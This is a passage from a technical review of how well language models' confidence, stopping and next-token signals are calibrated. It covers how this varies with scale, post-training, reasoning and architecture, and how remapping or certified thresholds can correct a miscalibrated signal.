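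The signal most like a decision to hand over was the "I know" score, which a model gives after reading a question and before answering it. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the larger models' scores were very well calibrated. On other kinds of question, calibration was often poor. These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model:

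| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on all four | Brier score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

On the last-word task, the model trained only on trivia gave nearly every question a low score. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every question a score of 0.5. Larger models' scores generally transferred better to new tasks than smaller models' scores, but even the largest model's scores weren't reliable on those tasks until its training included them.

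### Answers in the model's own words

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether scale affects the calibration of confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers. Many developers don't publish how much data or computation they used, so the researchers plotted calibration error against accuracy instead. For base models that answered directly, they found no correlation on any of the four question sets. They note that this differs from the multiple-choice results.

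Accuracy is an imperfect stand-in for scale, because a small model trained on a lot of data can be as accurate as a larger one trained on less. The plot shows that more capable base models weren't better calibrated, which is slightly different from showing that size has no effect. However, even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, so larger ones had little room to improve.

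Most of the post-trained models were overconfident, so the most accurate of them necessarily had small calibration errors. An overconfident model's calibration error is largest when it is certain of every answer, where it equals one minus the model's accuracy. The error can be as high as 0.60 at an accuracy of 0.40, but no higher than 0.05 at an accuracy of 0.95. After accounting for this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and calibration in these models either.

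### Higher accuracy can look like better calibration

The same problem affects any comparison between a weak model and a strong one. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.9. If a small version is right half the time, its ECE is 0.4. If a larger version is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.1, although the signal hasn't changed. The AUROC is 0.5 for both versions, because a constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score also falls, from 0.41 to 0.17, so it doesn't reveal the problem. If a still larger version were always right, its ECE would again be 0.1, but because of underconfidence.

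Real models behave much like this when they state their confidence in words. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a whole-number confidence score. The median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5 on school science questions:

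| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.834 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.875 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.979 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.922 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.941 | 0.655 |

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence. That sum stays between 0.83 and 0.98 while accuracy nearly triples, so ECE falls almost entirely because accuracy rises. The 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 1.5-billion one but had a slightly higher ECE, probably because it stated even higher confidence.

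AUROC rose modestly in this family, so the larger models' confidence became somewhat more informative. High accuracy didn't guarantee informative confidence, though. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.509.

Errors in a test can create the same illusion. Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of the version of TruthfulQA used in the study. A model that always chose the first option and stated a confidence of 0.9 would have been right every time, with an ECE of 0.1. Shen shuffled the options before testing, which reduced that strategy's accuracy to 24.8% and would have raised its ECE to about 0.65.

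This confound is less likely to explain the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues. A base model guessing among four options can give each a probability of about 0.25, so it can be calibrated even when its accuracy is low. They also found no noticeable relation between accuracy and calibration across BIG Bench tasks, but they compared tasks rather than model sizes, so this doesn't rule out the confound. A stronger test would give larger models harder questions, so that all sizes had similar accuracy, and then compare their calibration.

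### Predicting the next token

In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues published the broadest test of next-token probabilities by size. Their corrections to 45 models' predictions brought only small gains, but a gain that shrinks with size would suggest that larger models are better calibrated. One of the corrections gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset, so it can fix errors for individual tokens. The table shows its gains for the smallest and largest models in four families:

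| Family | Parameters | Gain, thousandths of a bit per byte | Gain, share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 2.19 | 0.17% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.78 | 0.11% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 7 million | 2.31 | 0.15% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 1.3 billion | 1.18 | 0.16% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 2.97 | 0.31% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.86 | 0.13% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.23 | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.12 | 0.02% |

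A byte is roughly one character of English. Pythia tokens averaged 4.7 bytes, so the Pythia gains are about 0.007 nats per token for the smallest model and 0.003 for the largest. Gains fell with model size in every family, but so did the loss. As a share of the loss, the gain barely changed in DataDecide, a family of research models trained on web text. The difference between the two Qwen2.5 models is also within the margin of error.

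The pattern was different for a simpler correction that adjusts only the probability of the most likely token. As model size increased, its gain fell from 0.174 to 0.007 thousandths of a bit per byte in Qwen2.5 but rose from 0.226 to 0.310 in Pythia. Whether Pythia's calibration improved with size therefore depends on which errors the correction can fix.

The study also measured ECE for the most likely token. In Qwen2.5 it fell from 1.33 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion (0.013 to 0.006 on the scale of Shen's table), so even the smallest model was well calibrated. Nearly all the improvement came by 14 billion parameters, and the change from there to 72 billion was too small to distinguish from zero.

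These results provide little evidence about stopping, because the test text was roughly the first 1,025 tokens of each of 96 long documents and so contained few endings, if any.

### Text the model writes itself

Cao and colleagues measured the drift in models' own text by comparing two averages:

H = mean of −log p(token) over text the model writes

L = mean of −log p(token) over text people write

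H is the model's entropy, which is the loss it would have if real text followed the model's probabilities. L is its actual loss on real text. A model has entropy calibration if H equals L, and the calibration error is the difference between them. H and L are averages, so a model could have entropy calibration and still give many individual tokens the wrong probability.

The researchers modeled error as a power of model size, using 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. For Wikipedia passages and stories, error barely changed with size in the older families, Pythia and Llama 2 (exponent about 0), but fell in the newer ones, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (about −0.13). For computer programs, error fell with size in both groups, with an exponent of about −0.2 in the older families and −0.35 in the newer ones.

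An exponent of −0.10 means that multiplying scale by k multiplies the error by k^(−0.10). Doubling the scale lowers the error by 7%, and a hundredfold increase lowers it by 37%. Cutting the error to a tenth would require a 10¹⁰-fold increase in scale, compared with a thousandfold increase if the exponent were −0.33.

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simplified model that learns by counting m training tokens. The i-th most frequent token has probability proportional to i^(−α), so rare tokens make up more of the text when α is smaller. The model generates text by drawing at random from its training tokens. If it draws one that appeared only once in training, it can't predict what comes next, and its entropy jumps and stays high.

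The error therefore depends on how often the model draws a token it saw only once. Such tokens typically have a probability of around 1/m. Since probability is proportional to i^(−α), their ranks are around m^(1/α), and the number of them grows in the same way. As a share of all m training tokens, they make up an amount proportional to

m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α − 1)

More data teaches the model many of the tokens that used to be rare, but it also introduces new ones. In the programs, α was 1.5, so the predicted exponent is −0.33. In the stories it was 1.114, which gives −0.10. For the Wikipedia passages α was 0.918, and the formula gives +0.09, which would mean that the error grows slightly with more data. (Strictly, the formula needs α above 1, because otherwise the probabilities of an endless list of tokens can't add up to 1.)

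These predictions are close to the measured exponents, but three collections of text are too few to establish the relationship. The formula is also in terms of the amount of training data, while the fitted curves use the number of parameters, which assumes that the two grow together. That isn't true of Pythia, whose models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula predicts no change with model size. This matches the results for prose but not the improvement on programs.

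### Why the results differ

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested all seven Qwen2.5 models in Cao and colleagues' study and all five Pythia models. On human text, the models' probabilities needed almost no correction at any size. On text the models generated, their entropy was much too high, and larger models were only slightly better. For prose, then, greater scale has done little to close the gap between calibration on human text and on generated text.

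The prompt format may explain why Kadavath and colleagues found a trend and Nakkiran and colleagues didn't. To answer with a letter, a model has to match its answer to a label such as "(B)". A small model may be able to name the first president but be bad at matching the name to its letter, which would make its probabilities for the letters poor. Answering in its own words doesn't require this step. The improvement from worked examples fits this explanation, since the examples teach the format without adding parameters. This is still a conjecture, because neither study tested both signals on the same models.

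Nakkiran and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions per test. Even with 10,000, chance alone can move measured accuracy by about one percentage point either way, so their plots would probably not have shown an improvement in answer calibration as small as the improvement in next-token ECE in Qwen2.5.

The argument that pre-training removes easy gains in loss doesn't imply a strong trend either, because even a small network may be able to learn the corrections for common kinds of text. If so, scale should matter most where the corrections are hard to learn, such as for rare events, unfamiliar formats and outcomes many steps ahead.

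### What larger networks contain

Larger models may also support better readouts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on the internal activations of 20 base models. In one task, the probe had to distinguish true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as which branch of the armed forces someone had served in. With a million labelled examples, the probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. The fitted curve was

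probe error = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model's size lowers the error by about 14%. In four other families, the reduction per doubling ranged from 7% to 24%.

This trend shows that the truth of a statement is easier to read from a larger network. It doesn't come from larger models giving more correct answers, because the statements and labels were the same for every model. Larger models also needed fewer labels. According to the fitted curves, the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance from chance to its best error, while the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240.

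The probes were tested only on discrimination, so their outputs may not match observed frequencies. The results also don't show that a model uses this information in its own control signals. Before researchers trained it, Qwen3-4B's closing token carried almost no information about whether an answer had settled, and a larger model could have the same problem.

### Parameters, tokens and computation

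"Scale" can mean more parameters, more training text or more computation, which is roughly proportional to the product of the first two. Few of these studies separate them. Kadavath and colleagues trained all their models on 850 billion tokens, so their trend is an effect of model size at a fixed amount of text. The largest model had 65 times as many parameters as the smallest and took about 65 times as much computation to train, but it was trained on only 16 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,060 for the smallest.

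Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a set of small models that does separate these factors. The models predict text one byte at a time, and the researchers trained each size on several amounts of data. The table compares pairs that share one factor, using the gain from a small neural network fitted to correct the predictions:

| Held constant | First model | Gain | Second model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
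| Data, 1.26 billion bytes | 6.3 million parameters | 0.83 | 50 million parameters | 0.18 |
| Data, 4.25 billion bytes | 21 million parameters | 0.58 | 170 million parameters | 0.38 |
| Computation, within 1% | 2.7 million parameters, 751 million bytes | 4.38 | 6.3 million parameters, 315 million bytes | 0.99 |
| Parameters, 6.3 million | 157 million bytes | 1.42 | 1.26 billion bytes | 0.83 |
| Parameters, 50 million | 1.26 billion bytes | 0.18 | 10.1 billion bytes | 0.38 |

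The gains are again in thousandths of a bit per byte. With the same data, the model with more parameters needed less correction. With the same computation, the larger model needed much less correction even though it was trained on less than half as much text. More data had no consistent effect, reducing the gain at 6.3 million parameters but increasing it at 50 million.

Parameters therefore seem to matter more than data for calibration in this range. But calibration barely improved above about 20 million parameters, and the models are thousands of times smaller than current ones. They also predict each byte from only 256 options, so the result may not apply to models with large vocabularies.

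### No direct test of stopping

A non-exhaustive search found no study that measures the calibration of a stopping signal across model sizes or training checkpoints. The closest is Kumar and colleagues' work on "stopping calibration" in speech recognition, which compares training methods and recording lengths but not model sizes. Ouro, which has an exit gate, comes in two sizes, but the gate's calibration hasn't been tested at either.

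We therefore have only indirect evidence on whether pre-training scale improves the calibration of control signals. The next-token results suggest that a small base model may already be well calibrated for EOS on ordinary text, which would leave little room for improvement with scale. In a model's own long outputs, the entropy results suggest that EOS calibration improves slowly with scale, if at all, although drifting text could affect stopping differently from other tokens. For abstaining and handing over, the "I know" score results suggest that larger models rank questions better but still need training on the task. We can infer little from any of these results about tokens that close a chain of reasoning, because base models usually have no such token.

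### An experiment with open checkpoints

Researchers could test EOS directly with public models. Pythia is the most convenient family. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints (copies saved during training), and that all sizes share one tokenizer and one order of training data.

The tester would collect about 10,000 complete documents that the models had not seen, including letters, articles, stories and programs. The tester would then check how the training data marked the ends of documents, run every checkpoint on the same collection, and record the EOS probability at each position. The main measure would be the ratio of predicted to actual endings, for each kind of document and each range of stopping probability. With 10,000 endings, the overall ratio would have a margin of error of about 2%. Because the endings are the same for every model,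 higher accuracy couldn't create a false improvement in calibration.

The checkpoints allow three comparisons:

- Final checkpoints of different sizes show the effect of parameters, because all the models have seen the same text.
- Successive checkpoints of one model show the effect of more training tokens.
- The 1.4-billion-parameter model at its final step, 143,000, has used about as much computation as the 12-billion one at step 17,000, so comparing them shows whether size matters at equal cost.

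The last two have a weakness. Developers usually make training adjustments smaller towards the end of a run, which improves the finished model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that Pythia's intermediate checkpoints have not each had their own reduction. An early checkpoint could therefore be worse calibrated than a model whose developers had planned to stop there. Training each checkpoint a little further with smaller and smaller adjustments would make the comparison fairer.

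Differences between training runs could also be mistaken for effects of model size. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Testing EOS calibration on all 50 models would show how much it varies by chance. The study also ran the Pythia models at higher numerical precision because of a known problem with the format used in training, which is sensible when the probabilities of interest are far below 1%.

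Testing a second model family would show whether the result is specific to Pythia. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied the order in which models acquire skills, using OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 20 checkpoints of each from the first trillion training tokens. The tester should also have every model generate documents at temperature 1 and compare their lengths with those of human documents.

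Testing the token that closes a chain of reasoning would take more work, because the tester would have to train base models of different sizes on the same reasoning traces and then force answers at many points. Accuracy would again be a confound, but here it could make larger models look worse. Suppose every model gives the closing token a probability of 0.05 at the end of each paragraph. If stopping is right at 20% of those points for a small model and 60% for a large one that finds answers sooner, the calibration error is 0.15 for the small model and 0.55 for the large one, even though their signals are identical. To avoid this, the tester could give the larger model harder problems, so that both models reach their answers after a similar share of their reasoning.

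## What do post-training, architecture and training data change?

In the published comparisons, post-training affects calibration more than model size does. Most of this evidence concerns confidence in answers, so it applies only indirectly to decisions to stop, abstain or call a tool.

### Three models from one lineage

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the base model. The second had also gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good responses to instructions. The third had gone through SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

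Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the loss. SFT uses cross-entropy, the same proper loss as pre-training. DPO minimises

−log σ(β · log[r(y_w)/r(y_l)])

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and r(y) is a response's current probability divided by its probability before DPO. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 70% of comparisons, and the model starts with equal probabilities for both. If β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of A over B by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. The model then almost never writes B. If people always prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the odds grow, without ever reaching a minimum.

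The DPO version had also seen extra data, which could have contributed to the difference. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) avoided this problem by training copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data with different methods. SFT cut average ECE on seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO made confidence less reliable, and so did GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours responses scoring above the average of a group of samples. But the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the training data covered the same seven tasks. The experiment shows that SFT can make such a model's confidence more reliable on tasks covered by its training data, but it doesn't show that SFT preserves a base model's calibration in general.

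### Base and post-trained pairs

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pairs of base and post-trained models on about 22,000 factual questions. As the signal, they used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which they compared with whether the answer was correct.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
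|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points. If confidence stayed the same, that drop would raise an overconfident model's ECE by about the same amount, so the drop explains less than half of the increase. Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times more common.

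Some of this comes from the chat format rather than the model's weights. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same prompts as the base models, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The paper concludes that the weights account for most of the increase, but its counts point the other way for two of the three. In Mistral-7B, confident errors rose from 63 to 1,630 with the chat format and to 864 without it, so changing the prompt removed 49% of the increase. It removed 85% in a Llama model and 66% in Qwen3-8B. (The counts also vary between experiments: Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison but 924 in this one.)

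The chat format may matter partly because it makes answers wordier. If a one-token name has probability 0.5 and every other token has probability 1, the geometric mean is 0.5 for the name alone but 0.92 for an eight-token sentence containing it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites another effect of the format, that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

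The same paper notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero score as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining does, so training towards such scores discourages abstention however uncertain the model is.

### Temperature and entropy

Post-training can act much like lowering the temperature. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looked very miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.80 to 0.64, without changing which option is more likely.

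They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The newer models that Huang and colleagues tested show signs of this. Disagreement among repeated samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, rescaling its confidence won't help identify which answers are wrong.

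Cao and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in longer texts. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of models' own writing, which is too high in base models, but raised their loss on human text. Lowering a base model's temperature had the same two effects. Instruction tuning left the largest models with too little entropy. Larger Qwen2.5 models changed more, but this pattern didn't hold reliably in other families. The drop in entropy helps explain how post-trained models can write long, coherent responses even though large base models still drift. The study didn't measure EOS separately, so it doesn't show whether response lengths also became too uniform.

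### When supervised tuning causes overconfidence

SFT can also harm calibration, so the type of loss isn't the full explanation. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compared open models on MMLU with and without instruction tuning, and the tuned versions were visibly overconfident. The models also became overconfident after SFT alone. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports similar harm in multilingual tests.

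Both papers point out that the test questions differ from the tuning data, so a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration on those questions. The multilingual study also suggests that fine-tuning makes the network's internal features less diverse, leaving less information to separate easy questions from hard ones.

Image classifiers show another way that cross-entropy training can produce overconfidence. Suppose a two-class classifier gets every training image right. Raising its confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers its training loss from 0.11 to 0.01. But if it gets only 90% of new images right, the same change raises its loss on those images from 0.33 to 0.47, while its accuracy stays the same.

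Nakkiran and colleagues explain that developers of image classifiers usually care about accuracy, so they often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. The difference in calibration therefore comes from training practice rather than from the type of data, and some image classifiers are well calibrated. Fine-tuning a language model for many passes over a small dataset could make it poorly calibrated for the same reason.

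### Decision tokens

A decision token states a model's choice, such as "B" or "unsafe", and its probability can serve as a confidence score. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured how this probability changes under SFT and GRPO. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 500 examples. These are the results on multiple-choice questions about common sense:

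| Parameters | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Before fine-tuning | 0.675 | 0.299 | 0.974 |
| 1.7 billion | SFT | 0.686 | 0.074 | 0.759 |
| 1.7 billion | GRPO | 0.737 | 0.244 | 0.981 |
| 8 billion | Before fine-tuning | 0.805 | 0.168 | 0.973 |
| 8 billion | SFT | 0.813 | 0.060 | 0.873 |
| 8 billion | GRPO | 0.838 | 0.148 | 0.986 |

GRPO lowered ECE, but only because accuracy rose. Average confidence, which the last column approximates, stayed near 0.98. SFT lowered confidence itself, and the improvement carried over to a second set of multiple-choice questions. (The paper calls the starting models "base", but they were probably Qwen's post-trained releases.)

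The SFT and GRPO models differed in more than their losses, since the SFT models answered immediately and the GRPO models reasoned first. To see what the reasoning contributed, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a starting model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different option. The decision switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token usually had a probability close to 1, so a high probability shows that the decision matches the reasoning's conclusion, not that the conclusion is right.

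This also limits what reinforcement learning can fix. In 64 responses per question sampled from the starting models, 95% to nearly 100% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only favour some of the model's own responses over others, and almost none of them were uncertain at the decision token.

A tool-call or abstention token that follows written reasoning could have the same problem. Suppose a model's reasoning favours calling a tool in 60 runs out of 100. The tool-call token's probability may be near 1 in those 60 runs and near 0 in the other 40. A tester would have to repeat the run to discover that the model's decision varies.

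### Confidence that reasoning models state

Reasoning seems to help when models state their confidence in words. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts of about 32 billion parameters. Each model chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Two of the six have identical published results on every dataset, so one set may be a copying error.)

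Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement. On trivia, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, and their accuracy was nearly the same. To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues edited this model's reasoning and asked for its answer and confidence again:

| What they removed | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
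|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Reasoning about its own confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| All reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking worsened ECE the most. That edit leaves only the arguments for the final answer, so it isn't surprising that the model became more confident. The result suggests that stated confidence depends heavily on the doubts the model has written down. Non-reasoning models also improved, with no change to their weights, when the prompt contained three examples of this style of reasoning. In one model, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

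Other studies found that more reasoning makes models overconfident:

- Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Confidence in wrong answers rose further with greater reasoning effort.
- Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently worsened calibration.
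- *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used questions from prediction markets. GPT-5.2 with very high reasoning effort was worse calibrated than simpler models.
- *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked for confidence before and after solving a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, although solving the problem first often helped elsewhere.

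These findings can be reconciled because Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning with non-reasoning models, whereas Mei and Lacombe varied how much a reasoning model reasons. When Yoon and colleagues made their models keep reasoning by adding "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve either. Considering alternatives may correct an overconfident first answer, while further reasoning may only add arguments for an answer the model has already chosen. The type of question also matters, since Yoon and colleagues did most of their detailed analysis on factual questions.

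A later comparison, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), also found that stated confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models. These models used a wider range of values. Multiples of five made up 61% of their stated percentages, compared with 91% for non-reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning can also train stated confidence directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that standard methods for doing this improved the Brier score and ECE but lowered AUROC.

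### Architecture

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to train different designs on the same data. *Mamba-3* (2026) did this at four model sizes, training every model on 100 billion tokens of web text. Mamba networks carry a compact summary of the text forward, whereas Transformers look back at all the earlier tokens. The paper compares the models' task performance but not their calibration. A non-exhaustive search found no study comparing the calibration of different architectures trained on the same ordinary text.

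Some evidence comes from artificial data. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) trained small networks on sequences in which each symbol's probability depends only on the last few symbols. Researchers can calculate the best possible prediction for such sequences. For example, if every transition probability was equally likely at the start and 1 has followed 0 six times out of eight, the best estimate of the probability that 1 will follow the next 0 is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7.

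A single-layer Mamba network came close to the best possible loss, which a single-layer Transformer could not do. With more layers, Mamba's loss was still closer to the best possible than the Transformer's. So architecture can affect how accurately a small network learns probabilities. But the excess loss combines calibration and discrimination errors, and large Transformers may not have the same difficulty as small ones.

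The earlier results for EOS in translation models don't settle the question either, because label smoothing probably contributed to the difference between the recurrent networks and the Transformer.

### Pre-training data

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pre-training data. Model A's data was a high-quality dataset repeated four times, while Model B's data included that dataset once, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to give an "I know" score for trivia questions.

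They wanted to know whether the score reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. The two models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, so the test used the 650 questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right:

| Average "I know" score | Only A is right | Only B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

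Each model gave the questions it could answer scores only about six percentage points higher than the ones it couldn't. A perfect score would be high for the first group and low for the second, so much of the signal seems to reflect how hard a question is in general.

The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than Model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. The two models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. A hand-over score trained for one model may therefore work fairly well for another, but its threshold would need retesting.

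This experiment compares what the scores respond to, not how well each model's probabilities match observed frequencies, and the mixtures differ in both quality and repetition. It therefore doesn't show which data produces better calibration. No study found in the search varied the pre-training mixture and measured calibration.

### What comparisons can't separate

Differences between model families are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cao and colleagues suspect that calibration error in long texts fell faster with model size in newer families because of their data mixtures, especially a late stage of training on better and less varied text. But they couldn't test this, because only Pythia, of the four families they studied, has public training details. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that even the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed less correction than a Pythia model with 24 times as many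 parameters, but the two families also differ in training text and recipe.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version avoids part of this problem, because the two share an architecture and pre-training. The post-trained version still combines the effects of SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning and a chat format. Where a model is public after each stage, as with the three versions of Mistral-7B, comparing the stages can separate some of these effects.

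Researchers could test EOS calibration in the same lineage by running all three versions on unseen responses of the kind used for SFT and comparing predicted with actual endings, counting every token that ends a response.

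## Can a miscalibrated signal be corrected, and does the correction hold on new tasks?

After training, a developer can correct a miscalibrated signal by converting its values into accurate probabilities. Alternatively, the developer can leave the values unchanged and choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit. Both methods need labelled examples, so the correction may fail on tasks that differ from those examples. Developers can also train the model itself to report better probabilities.

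### Remapping the signal

Platt scaling replaces each probability p with

p′ = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The developer picks the constants a and b that minimise cross-entropy on labelled examples. Temperature scaling is the same with b fixed at 0 and a equal to 1/τ, so it has only one number to fit.

Suppose a model's confidence in its forced answer is 0.90 at 500 points, where 300 answers are right, and 0.99 at another 500, where 450 are right. Platt scaling with a = 0.75 and b = −1.24 maps these values to 0.60 and 0.90, which match the observed frequencies. It would map a new value of 0.95 to 0.72. Temperature scaling fits best at a temperature of 2.6, which gives 0.70 and 0.85. This removes most of the overconfidence, but 0.70 is still too high and 0.85 is now too low.

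Neither method changes the ranking (as long as a is positive), so AUROC stays the same. A rule that stops above 0.95 on the old scale makes the same decisions as one that stops above 0.72 on the new scale. Remapping helps when the number has to be weighed against the consequences of a decision, but it can't make a poor signal more informative. Improving the signal requires extra information, such as the coverage of the source sentence, which Kumar and Sarawagi use in their correction for EOS.

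A program samples EOS instead of comparing its probability with a threshold, so remapping that probability changes when the text ends. Adding b to the EOS logit multiplies the odds of stopping by exp(b), so b = −0.69 halves them. This leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged, whereas changing the temperature would alter them too. An offset fitted on reference text may still be wrong for text the model writes itself.

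### Choosing a threshold with a bounded error rate

An operator who only needs to know when to stop can do without accurate probabilities. Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether each possible threshold is safe. Dong and colleagues apply it to reasoning models. They count a question as lost if full reasoning answers it correctly and early stopping doesn't, and the operator sets the largest acceptable share of lost questions, α. The steps are:

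1. List the thresholds from most to least cautious before looking at the calibration questions.
2. Apply the most cautious one to n calibration questions and count the losses, k.
3. Calculate the chance of k or fewer losses if the true rate were α.
4. If that chance is at most 5%, certify the threshold and test the next one. Stop at the first failure.
5. Use whichever certified threshold costs least.

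Testing many thresholds would normally make it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. The fixed order prevents this, because the procedure can't certify any unsafe threshold unless the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

If the true loss rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no losses in n questions is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Certifying a loss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 questions. The minimum rises to 93 with one loss and 124 with two. A 1% limit takes at least 299 questions, with no losses. With 250 questions, a threshold can have at most six losses (2.4%) and still pass at the 5% limit, so the loss rate at a certified threshold is usually well below the limit.

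Conformal risk control needs fewer examples because it bounds the expected loss. When each question is either lost or not, it chooses the least cautious threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

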